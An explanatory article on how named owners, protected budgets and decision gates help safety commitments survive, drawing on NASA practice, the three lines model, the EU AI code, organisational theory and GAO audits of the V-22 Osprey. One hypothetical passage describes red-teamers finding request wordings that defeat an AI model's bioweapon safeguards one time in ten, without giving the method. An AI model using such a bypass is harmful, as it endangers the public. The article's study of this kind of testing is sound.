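# Accountable owners, budgets and decision gates for safety commitments in AI companies and other high-hazard organisations

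## What owners, budgets and decision gates are

Organisations that build hazardous or unfamiliar technology, such as aircraft, spacecraft and large AI models, make safety commitments. A safety commitment is a stated promise to do, fund or refrain from something to reduce the risk of harm. For example, an aircraft manufacturer may promise to replace a weak part across a whole fleet, or an AI company may promise to test a model before selling access to it.

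People tend to make safety commitments in calm conditions, when the sacrifices needed to keep them are some way off. Often other people have to keep them, when a launch date is close, money is short and a rival's product is already on sale. A commitment can lapse without anyone deciding to break it, through a series of small choices that each looked sensible to whoever made them.

Managers and regulators have three common tools against this: a named owner for the promise, a budget tied to it, and a formal point at which someone can stop the work. All three are older than the AI industry, and the clearest definitions come from government project offices and space agencies.

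### The three mechanisms

An accountable owner is the one named person who must answer for whether the organisation keeps a commitment, whoever does the work. *About this guidance*, the UK government's guide for officials who lead public projects, distinguishes accountability from responsibility. A responsible person has some control over a task, or a duty to do it as part of a wider job, and several people can share that responsibility. An accountable person must justify decisions to someone with greater authority. Each decision can have only one accountable person, who cannot delegate or share the role. That person can also approve, reject or veto. This power seems essential, since an owner without it could only be blamed afterwards. It still has limits. A department can, for instance, cap what the owner may spend without further approval, and the owner's appointment letter should record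 the limits of their authority.

A resource link connects a commitment to the money, staff, time or computing power it needs, and is recorded in the organisation's real budget, not just in a plan that the finance department has never seen. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists staff, money, access to information and computing power as resources that the people who manage severe risks should receive. Time is easy to forget. NASA calls the allowances for uncertainty in a project's budget and schedule "margin", and observes that projects typically use them up as they go. Safety testing often comes near the end of a schedule, so it gets whatever margin is left after earlier delays.

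A decision gate is a set point at which work may not continue until a named person or body has reviewed specified evidence and given approval. NASA calls its version a key decision point, the event at which a designated authority determines whether a project is ready for its next phase. NASA keeps this decision separate from the technical reviews that come before it, which produce findings rather than a yes or no. If the people at a safety meeting have no power to hold up the work, the meeting is a briefing, even if the organisation calls it a gate.

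### How one promise lapses

A hypothetical company announces in January that, before it releases any model, six specialists will spend four weeks trying to get past the safeguards that stop the model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The company says it will fix what they find. Its next model is due in September.

Suppose first that nobody owns the promise. The policy team wrote it and has moved on. The testers are waiting for the product managers to say the model is ready, but the product managers think testing began weeks ago on an earlier version. Nobody checks until late August. Each team has done its own work, but none was responsible for noticing that the company was falling behind on the promise.

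The promise might instead have an owner, the head of safeguards, but no resources. In July she asks for her six specialists. Four are busy with faults that customers have reported, and the training team has the computer chips she needs booked until mid-August. She complains, but the people and chips are committed to other teams' work. Two testers get nine days. The company can still truthfully say that it tested the model, but it did not do the testing it promised.

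If the owner also has the specialists and the chips but there is no decision gate, the team can still finish on time. In the third week, it finds a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards about one time in ten, and it puts its report in a shared folder. The marketing department chose the launch date in the spring, and nobody is required to read the report before then. The company releases the model on that date and fixes the problem six weeks later.

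With all three mechanisms in place, the head of safeguards takes the finding to a person who can hold the release. That person may still decide badly, but they have to decide with the result in front of them, and the decision is recorded under their name.

### Going ahead anyway

An organisation can properly pass a gate with a known risk remaining or a requirement unmet. Some danger nearly always remains after an organisation has taken every precaution it planned, and NASA calls this residual risk. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to carry on with a known risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. A waiver is formal permission to pass a gate without meeting one of its requirements.

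Accepting a risk and granting a waiver are easy to confuse, and the invented company shows why they should be kept separate. An executive accepts a risk if she reads about the one-in-ten failure and approves the release because a second filter catches most of the dangerous answers. She grants a waiver if she approves the release after two weeks of testing instead of four. She knows what she is accepting in the first case but may not in the second, because the testers would have found the problem in the two weeks that were cut.

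A waiver can also mislead people who never hear of it. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a project that waived a requirement had to notify the next level of management because others higher up might be relying on that requirement, for example in a risk analysis of a larger system, without the project knowing. Similarly, if an outside agency paying for a mission did not want NASA's project rules to apply, its agreement with NASA had to list each rule they would not follow.

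Paperwork of this kind can make exceptions visible but also routine. NASA now lets a project list all its departures from the project rules in a single table, with a justification for each, and signing the project plan approves them all. Some types of project can use a table that managers have approved in advance. This saves a lot of effort on requirements that plainly do not fit, such as human-safety certification for a robotic probe. But one signature can cover many waivers, so the scrutiny each receives depends largely on how closely the signatory reads. People who think a decision is wrong can raise a "formal dissent", a disagreement serious enough to call for a prompt decision by higher management.

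The European Commission tries to limit discretion at decision gates by asking companies that sign its code to describe in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Companies write this standard themselves but have to justify it, and they usually base it on measurable levels of model capability. They add a safety margin, partly because tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and proceed only if the risk meets the standard.

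### Who checks the work

An embedded safety function consists of safety staff who report to the managers of the work they check. An independent safety function has a reporting line and a budget separate from that work. Embedded staff are likely to see problems early because they are close to the work, but the manager whose launch they might delay also decides their pay and their next job. Independent staff avoid that pressure, but they are further from the work and may see problems later.

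For oversight, separate funding matters as much as a separate boss. At NASA, the engineering, safety and medical officials known as technical authorities are funded independently of the projects they oversee. The money may still come from the project side of the agency, but NASA requires that nobody can use it to influence the officials' technical judgement.

The most widely used scheme for arranging these roles is the three lines model, which separates those who run a risk, those who advise and challenge them, and those who audit both. A board sits above all three lines. The model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body for auditors inside organisations. The July 2026 revision in the IIA's *Statements of Position* keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). The European Commission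 gives AI companies a very similar set of roles, and a large company that adopts them in full can presume it has met the code's requirement for clear responsibilities.

| Duty | In the three lines model | At an AI company, under the European Commission's code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board | A board committee, or an independent council |
| Running the risk (first line) | Managers who deliver the product or service | Executives in charge of research or products |
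| Advice and challenge (second line) | Risk and compliance specialists | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Audit (third line) | Internal auditors who answer to the board | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Both schemes make the first line, the people who run the business that creates a risk, responsible for managing it. At an AI company, those are the executives who most want to release the model. The argument for this arrangement is that they control the work and can ignore a risk that belongs to a separate department. The argument against it is their incentives. *Internal audit*, from the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, relays an analysis of why the three-lines model arguably failed in several banking scandals. Banks may have tied first-line pay and promotion to financial targets, the second line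 lacked independence and expertise, and the auditors' poor judgement of risk could lead them to examine the wrong areas.

The second line does not fully solve the problem either. In its 2020 model, since updated, the IIA held that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", even where they report directly to the board, because their advice forms part of management's decisions. Internal audit is independent, but it stays independent by taking no management decisions. The model therefore gives nobody outside the business the power to stop a release, and an organisation that wants a risk officer to have a veto must add that power.

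*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposed that AI companies use the model to assign and coordinate roles. It did not cover how a company should identify or assess the risks, so a company could assign every role in the table and still run the wrong tests.

### From training to release

An AI model begins as a long and expensive training run, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts large amounts of text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Staff test the model throughout, first with quick automatic checks and later with more thorough attempts to draw out dangerous abilities. The company's own employees often start using the model before the public sees it, for instance to write software, which is called internal deployment. Release means making the model available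 outside the company, perhaps to a few vetted customers first, then to anyone through an online service or as downloadable weights. A company can withdraw an online service, but it cannot recall copies of the weights. A gate placed only at release comes too late to prevent harm during internal deployment, which is one reason the European Commission applies its test to a model's development and use as well as its sale.

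The frontier safety framework is supposed to govern these steps. It is an AI company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to develop or release a model. Companies also use other names, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". Twelve companies had published one when Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The researchers recommend a design centred on an if-then rule. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, the company must have safeguards of a stated strength in place, and it pauses if it cannot achieve them.

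### When a commitment has survived

A commitment has survived if it is still in force, still funded and still able to change a decision. It needs all three.

It can be hard to tell whether a promise is still in force, because companies revise their policies, sometimes for good reasons. The invented company might find a better test and drop the old one. The European Commission asks signatories to attach a record of what changed, and why, to every new version of their framework, which at least lets its AI Office tell whether a company has replaced a commitment or backed away from it. A promise can also stay on a website for years after the team behind it has gone. Whether it is funded depends on how many testers the current budget covers, for how many weeks and on which machines.

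The ability to change a decision is the hardest part to observe. If a gate has approved every model it reviewed, the teams may have prepared well because they knew the gate was there, or the approval may have been a formality, and the number of approvals doesn't show which. It helps to know whether anyone could have said, before the test, which result would delay the release, and whether a bad result ever led to a later date, a narrower release or a stronger safeguard. The European Commission asks companies to report how they reached each decision to proceed, and under what foreseeable conditions their reasons would no longer hold.

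Survival is a lower bar than safety, since a company can faithfully keep a promise to run a useless test.

### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence settles whether owners, budgets and gates help safety commitments survive. Theory explains why they might work and how they might fail, but not how often either happens. Government auditors of defence programmes, such as the Osprey tiltrotor aircraft, can read the files to see who owned a hazard and whether work on it was funded. But they tend to look at programmes already in trouble, and seldom have a similar programme without the mechanism for comparison. Accident inquiries examine single decisions in more depth than audits do, but they start from a disaster, so they don't examine launches that a gate rightly stopped.

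Statistical studies cover many firms at once, but a firm that appoints a risk officer probably differs from its competitors in other ways too, which makes the officer's effect hard to isolate. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, but they usually involve short tasks with little at stake.

Company policies and laws on AI show exactly what has been promised or required, but not what happened afterwards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own comparison. The record of what AI companies have done is the most direct evidence, but it is short, and much of it comes from the companies themselves or from people who have left them.

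## Why these mechanisms should work, and how theory says they can fail

### When speed is easier to measure than safety

A company can easily tell whether a product shipped on time, but it is much harder to tell how much safer a month of careful testing made it, because a serious accident may be rare with or without the testing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay people when it can measure some of their tasks better than others. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

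The mathematics is fairly simple with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Call the employee's effort on speed t₁ and effort on safety t₂. The employer sees x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ², and pays a wage of αx + β, which is a salary β plus a bonus α for each unit of measured speed. The employee chooses the efforts that give the highest pay after subtracting C, the personal cost of effort. The employer then sets the bonus to maximise the combined gain to both of them:

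B − C − ½rα²σ²

Here B is the value of the work to the employer and r is the employee's dislike of risk. The last term is the cost of making someone's income depend on a noisy measure. If the employee does some of each task, the best bonus is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on speed, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on safety. The double subscripts show how the cost of extra effort on one task changes with effort on either task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of safety effort lost for each unit of speed effort gained. So the first bracket is the value of extra effort on speed minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. The second bracket reduces the bonus further if the measure is noisy.

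Suppose a launch manager willingly spends 20 hours a week on speed and 20 on safety for a flat salary. An extra hour on speed is worth $1,000 to the company and an hour on safety is worth $1,600, but each extra hour on speed takes half an hour from safety. If the company can measure speed perfectly, the best bonus is $1,000 − ($1,600 × ½), or $200 an hour. A company that forgot about safety would offer the full $1,000. If every $100 of bonus draws one more hour into speed, the results are:

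| Bonus per hour of speed | Hours on speed | Hours on safety | Change in value of work | Cost of extra effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | – | – | – |
| $200 | 22 | 19 | +$400 | $200 | +$200 |
| $1,000 | 30 | 15 | +$2,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |

The manager in the bottom row works five more hours each week and the company is worse off, even though she has broken no rules and still cares about safety. If an hour of safety work were worth $2,500, the formula would give a negative bonus, and the company would do better to pay a flat salary than to reward speed.

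Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine a more extreme case, in which an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and the work is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one, so a flat salary is best. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can pay for speed more safely.

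With a protected safety budget, the launch manager cannot reassign the testers and machines used for safety work. An extra hour spent on speed then takes nothing from safety, so the deduction disappears and the company can pay the full $1,000 bonus. A separate safety job has a similar effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker rewards. By this reasoning, a head of safety's bonus should not depend on the launch date. But neither arrangement guarantees careful work, because the company still cannot measure care.

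The same article offers some support for owners and gates. In its two-worker model, an employer should never make both workers' pay depend on the same task, because that exposes two people instead of one to random error in measuring performance. This argument for a single owner differs from the one suggested by bystander experiments, in which people hold back because someone else might act. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should restrict competing activities most tightly where performance is hardest to measure. They had in mind restrictions such as a ban on personal phone calls at work, but the same logic seems to support gates on launches. A company can forbid a launch before the testers report, even if it cannot tell how hard they worked.

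Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their own analysis exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. An engineer designing a valve decides how safe to make it and how quickly to finish it at the same time, so a separate budget line cannot divide the two. Their result also depends on the assumption that the tasks compete for effort. If careful work makes fast work easier for the employee (C₁₂ is negative), a reward for speed improves safety too.

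### Drift towards the boundary

The multitask model explains a choice about pay at one moment, whereas Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, tried to explain how an organisation can become more dangerous over years without anyone choosing that. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, a workload staff will not accept, and unsafe work. Managers push away from the first and staff push away from the second. People constantly try small variations in how they work and tend to keep those that save money or effort, so work is likely to drift slowly towards the safety boundary.

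Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so someone who weakens one layer sees nothing go wrong and may get little warning of an accident. The remaining safety margin depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. He argued that if the final mistake had not happened, another would probably have triggered the same kind of accident later.

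A protected safety budget is a layer that can wear away in this way, because cutting it saves money immediately and usually causes no visible harm. Rasmussen was also sceptical of simply widening the margin, since people may use it up, as some drivers did when they got anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary, but only while they last. He preferred to make the boundary explicit and let people learn to work near it. A decision gate could help with this if the organisation sets out in advance what evidence would stop the work.

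*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's account into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift he described. His assumptions are therefore enough to produce drift, but the simulation doesn't show how often real organisations drift.

### When waivers become normal

In Rasmussen's account, people approach the boundary without seeing it. The people the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied saw the warning signs, wrote them down and formally approved them, which is a harder problem for anyone who relies on gates.

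Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes eroded the rubber seals, called O-rings, in these joints. They investigated and tried fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept coming back, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. NASA waived the requirements that governed the seals, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, which made a little erosion acceptable, and it kept flying without stopping to redesign the joint. When later flights brought more erosion, NASA accepted that too.

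Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers had analysis and a run of successful flights to support their decisions, and Vaughan did not think anyone was knowingly gambling. She described the result as "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Staff had followed every prescribed procedure, according to Astronomy magazine's account of her work.

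A gate can therefore operate as designed while its standard loosens. Suppose a company's rule says that no more than 5% of attempts to defeat a safeguard may succeed. The company waives the rule for a product that scores 7%, and no harm follows. It then waives the rule for the next product, which scores 9%, and for the one after that, which scores 12%. Each waiver might be defensible when compared with the last, but nobody has decided that 12% is acceptable when the rule says 5%. The obvious countermeasure is to judge every waiver against the original requirement and list all earlier waivers beside it.

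Sensible learning can look the same, because some requirements are too strict and twenty good flights are a reason to relax them. The difference is whether anyone understands why the unexpected result occurred and how much margin remains. People at NASA took the flights that returned safely as evidence that the joint was an acceptable risk, when those flights showed only that it had not failed yet. Vaughan saw a similar process behind the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

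### How much can organisation achieve?

Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts both allow that a better-run organisation could be safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, thought that some technologies limit how much better organisation can help. *Accidents, Normal* summarises his theory in terms of two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers and operators did not expect. It is tightly coupled if it has so little slack that trouble spreads before people can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. Nuclear plants have both properties, and in such systems several small failures will occasionally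 combine to defeat the safeguards.

The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could have handled any one of them on its own. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device, which illustrates Perrow's worry that added protection can create new ways to fail. He also argued that tight coupling calls for fast central decisions while complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the equipment, and that it may be impossible to organise for both. An accountable owner at the top could therefore have the authority to act but not understand the problem. Perrow's remedies were mostly to redesign hazardous systems, shrink them, move them away from people or close them.

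High reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, are more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed the good records to practices that others might copy. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists several, including backup channels for communication and decisions, constant training, learning from near misses, and authority for those nearest a danger to respond. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

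Scott Sagan tested the two theories in 1993 against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who is hardly a neutral judge, the evidence went against high reliability theory. Sagan's main addition was politics inside organisations. Military units had their own interests to protect, so training was often ineffective, people failed to learn from accidents, and production pressure took priority over safety. This matters for accountable owners because an owner who will be blamed for a near miss has a reason not to report it.

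Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. They criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow classes aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash, while mining and oil refining have worse records than his scheme would suggest. Coupling is also partly a design choice. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors.

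Leveson and colleagues' objection to high reliability theory is more damaging for anyone hoping to copy its practices. Researchers picked organisations because they were safe, then credited that safety to whatever the organisations did. Most of these organisations used stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was close to being their whole purpose. The aircraft carriers were at peace, so a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without giving up much. The one clear case Leveson and colleagues found of an organisation that puts safety first without compromise is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to stop submarines from flooding. No submarine was lost through a failure of hull integrity in the programme's first 45 years, but it has a narrow goal and no competitors. A carrier sailor's power to abort a landing is also limited. The sailor can only move the operation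 towards a state that is nearly always safe, and so doesn't need to understand the whole operation.

Despite the phrase "normal accident", Perrow regards true system accidents as rare and most accidents as preventable failures of parts or people. He counts Challenger, Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical disaster as preventable. Owners, budgets and gates could therefore in principle prevent many accidents, even if he is right that system accidents are unavoidable.

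### Structures that do not touch the work

A company can also have all three mechanisms on paper and gain little from them. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect to see them. If the structures get in the way of daily work, managers keep the two apart, which is called decoupling. A company might appoint a safety officer to reassure regulators and then leave the officer out of launch meetings.

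Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy says. Haack and Schoeneborn call this the "classic" notion in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014). In means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but does not achieve the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that pressure for accountability and transparency is pushing organisations to align their practices with their policies.

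That pressure could make means–ends decoupling more common. An auditor can confirm that a review took place and that the right people signed, but it is much harder to judge whether the review made anyone safer. A company that wants a clean audit may then put its effort into the meetings and signatures, for much the same reason that the launch manager put hers into speed. Part of the remedy is to look at what companies' activities achieve as well as whether companies carry them out, as *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers who study corporate responsibility to do.

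Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, is not always deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm left its response to local units without coordinating them, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged unintentionally. A named owner with a real budget might close an unintentional gap, but would do less about a deliberate one, because the executives who want the gap also choose the owner.

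### Embedded or independent safety staff

The best argument for embedding safety staff in the teams they check is that the most important safety decisions come early. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans to return people to the Moon and found that attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because they caused more rework. Emphasising safety early improved both the schedule and the budget. An outside reviewer who arrives shortly before launch has missed the chance to make changes while they are inexpensive. Embedded staff also know which test results the engineers privately distrust, and colleagues may tell them things they would not tell an inspector.

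Shared goals also matter, because engineers can treat safety as someone else's problem if it belongs to another department. Rasmussen expected that if rules set safety goals and left the methods to companies, safety would become part of ordinary operating decisions. He thought this would merge the safety organisation with line management and make the traditional, separate safety organisation obsolete.

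The argument for independence is that when safety and the schedule conflict, a project manager who sets an embedded specialist's pay can also move the specialist's staff to more urgent work, and may sincerely believe that the move is temporary. An independent team can object without risking its pay or staff, and may also notice what insiders have stopped seeing. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour that outsiders see as deviant can become normal and acceptable to people within an organisation.

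Independence has its own weaknesses. Outsiders usually depend on the project for data and explanations, and if they review it for years they can come to accept the same exceptions. An independent team can also be easy to ignore, and people inside an organisation often see policy–practice decoupling in this form.

The disagreement is largely about whether people more often fail to learn of a danger in time or know about it but cannot stop the work. Embedding specialists addresses the first problem, and independence addresses the second. An organisation with the resources for both might embed specialists during design and give someone outside the programme the power to stop a launch. NASA's separately funded technical authorities partly follow this approach.

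### What would count as evidence

These theories are easier to apply after an accident than to test. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged some systems to be complex partly because he knew they had accidents. A fair test would classify the systems before looking at their accident records. He cites research that measured complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants and supported his theory.

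| Theory | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask model | Safety effort falls when rewards for speed rise, and falls less where safety has its own staff or budget | Stronger rewards for speed leave shared safety staff and time untouched |
| Drift | Safety margins shrink under cost pressure during years without accidents | Margins hold steady under sustained pressure with no effort to protect them |
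| Normalisation of deviance | Reviewers accept larger departures after earlier ones caused no harm | Reviewers keep returning to the original limit despite a run of successes |
| Normal accident theory | Complex, tightly coupled plants have more system accidents than simpler plants with similar hazards and equally good management | Good management removes the difference |
| High reliability theory | Organisations that adopt the practices become safer than similar ones that do not, including under competition | The practices are equally common in organisations with poor records |
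| Decoupling | Companies add safety posts and reviews while budgets, decisions or results stay the same | New posts and reviews regularly change what gets funded or launched, and harm falls |
| Case for embedded staff | Embedded teams find and fix more serious problems during design | Independent teams find them just as early |
| Case for independent staff | Independent reviewers delay or change more launches when the evidence is bad | Embedded staff stop work just as often when the evidence is equally bad |

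## What defence audits found

Defence audits can trace a safety commitment from when it is made to when it is funded. The most detailed recent ones concern the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane.

### How the US military accepts a risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known by its number, MIL-STD-882E, is a standard method for identifying, classifying and reducing the hazards of military equipment. Engineers give each hazard one rating for how bad the result could be and another for how likely it is. A catastrophic result includes a death or the loss of an aircraft. The two ratings together determine the level of risk, as in this matrix from NDIA, a defence industry association:

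| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (I) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (II) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (III) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (IV) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under the policy NDIA quotes, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk needs an official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a high risk needs the top acquisition official in that part of the department. Since March 2007, the responsible official has had to accept the risk before people are exposed to the hazard. A representative of the equipment's users must also formally agree to serious and high risks. According to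 the extract from the standard in AcqNotes' *Element 7*, officials must also accept the revised risk if accidents or new data later show that a hazard is worse than engineers thought.

The standard therefore combines an accountable owner with a decision gate, and requires more senior people to decide on bigger risks. One weakness is that the rank of the person who signs depends on an estimate. If engineers decide that a catastrophic failure is improbable rather than remote, the decision passes from the executive officer to the programme manager, who is closer to the schedule and the budget.

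The matrix also rates each hazard on its own. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the Osprey has 12 unresolved hazards that are catastrophic and remote, with "remote" meaning at least once per million flight hours. If each occurred once per million hours, one of the 12 would occur about every 83,000 hours. But the matrix does not combine 12 serious risks into a high risk, so nobody more senior has to accept the total. A review by the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the aircraft, found that the command did not regularly revisit its airworthiness certificates to account for accumulated risk.

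The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), also requires large programmes to have an independent assessment of technical risk before major development and production decisions. Someone outside the programme's chain of command must approve the assessment. This gate comes too early to help with many of the Osprey's problems, which engineers found or properly understood only after the aircraft entered service in 2007.

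### The Osprey backlog

Four Osprey crashes have killed 20 service members since 2022. A congressional subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate, and GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) was the result. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, her testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, broke down the 79 risk assessments that the aircraft's programme office had identified since 2010. These were their positions in June 2025:

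| Status | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 45 | The office had finished its planned changes to equipment or procedures and accepted the remaining risk |
| Open | 19 | The office had identified the risk but had not yet analysed it or responded with such a change |
| Monitored | 15 | The office was watching for trends before choosing a response |

Six of the monitored risks are general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the office accepts for the life of the aircraft. That leaves 28 unresolved risks, with a median age of about nine years. Seventeen of them had been unresolved for six to 14 years.

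Over the 15½ years from January 2010 to June 2025, the office averaged about five newly identified risks a year (79 ÷ 15.5) and about three closures (45 ÷ 15.5), so the list grew by roughly two a year. At that closure rate, it would need almost ten years to close the remaining 28, even if engineers found no new ones. The actual pace probably varied from year to year.

Nine years is not the typical time to fix a hazard, because the risks that the office resolved quickly have dropped out of the sample. Unresolved risks are also not always neglected. The Air Current notes that the programme describes some as "controlled" and has already reduced others, such as the danger of the cabin collapsing in a crash.

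Programme officials gave GAO several reasons for the delays, most of them involving money. The offices that would have to pay for a fix, called resource sponsors, did not consistently agree to fund it. Difficult engineering projects took years, and funding priorities changed in the meantime. The programme also serves three armed services with very different fleets. In June 2025 the Marine Corps had 348 Ospreys, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29. Fixing every aircraft requires all three to provide money and take aircraft out of use. NAVAIR's reviewers similarly concluded that the programme had not "developed, adequately resourced and implemented" plans to reduce its risks in time.

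#### Two hazards in detail

The first is hard clutch engagement, in which a clutch slips and then grips again, sending a surge of power through the aircraft. Crews first experienced it in 2010, and the programme rated it a serious risk. The programme redesigned the clutch and updated its guidance and simulators, but its engineers did not fully understand the failure. A hard clutch engagement killed five Marines in June 2022. The programme set no limit on how long the clutch could stay in use until 2023, according to NAVAIR findings reported by The Air Current.

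The second hazard is tiny impurities in the steel of the gears, which can make them crack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the same review that this defect dated back to 2006, but that the programme office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024. Four months before that, eight service members had died in a crash off Japan after a gear failed. The Air Current had previously reported that internal assessments showed NAVAIR had known about the impurities for over a decade and had not told the crews. The two accounts differ on how formally the office had assessed the danger before the crash. On either account, crews flew for years with a risk they had not had a proper chance to agree to, which the standard's rule about users is meant to prevent.

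The cases point to different remedies. The decision gate seems to have failed for the gears, since nobody reported a known defect to the right official in time. For the clutch, the programme did assess the hazard and spend money on it. A stricter gate might have helped there only if someone had been willing to restrict flying until engineers understood the fault.

#### Owners, dates and funding in 2024

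In 2024 the programme office began writing action plans that named an owner, an expected completion date and a source of funding for each safety improvement. It also started monitoring progress during the year. This is close to the combination of owner and resource link that the programme had lacked, but Moldafsky described three gaps:

- The plans covered the aircraft and its parts, but not risks such as overworked maintenance staff and inexperienced crews. Units had raised these among their top safety concerns, and the programme office had ruled them out of scope because each armed service manages its own people.
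- NAVAIR's changes dealt with the Navy and Marine Corps versions of the aircraft and left out information on the Air Force's.
- Nobody had the job of reviewing all the efforts periodically and telling Osprey units how they were going.

The Osprey reviews of 2001, 2009 and 2017 included no way to track whether their recommendations were followed, and had little effect. NAVAIR's reviewers acknowledged this in a passage quoted in Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks*. In the latest review, they proposed a steering board that would report to top officials every year, according to Military Times' *V-22 Osprey at risk of more catastrophic mishaps, Navy review finds* (2025). NAVAIR says it is now holding regular progress reviews.

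It is too early to tell whether the new plans work. The review set targets of August 2025 for having a plan for every open risk, and 2033 and 2034 for finishing the main gearbox repairs, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). The first delivery of gears made from cleaner steel has already slipped from summer 2025 to January 2026. In December 2024, the programme estimated that those gears should prevent about 85% of failures from impurities, but that the risk would remain "serious", so someone senior will have to keep accepting it. The Department of Defense agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but all five were still open in July 2026.

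#### The case for the defence

In *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, defence analyst Robbin Laird (2025) argues that GAO treated the Osprey unfairly by concentrating on a bad two-year period and giving too little weight to comparisons with other aircraft. From 2015 to 2024, the Marine Corps version had about 2.56 Class A accidents (the most severe category) per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the Marine Corps average of 2.67. Laird blames rising accident rates across many fleets on too little money for maintenance, too few flying hours and less experienced crews.

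GAO also counted Class B accidents, which are less severe but still serious. On that measure, the Marine Corps Osprey was among the ten worst of 21 aircraft types in nine years out of ten. The Air Force version had the highest rate of 37 types in five of the nine years GAO analysed. Laird's average does not cover the Air Force version, so both sets of figures can be right. He has a point about the recent spike, though. GAO found that accident rates in 2023 and 2024 were between 36% and 88% above each service's earlier average, but these increases are based on only 18 accidents, so a few more or fewer would change them a lot.

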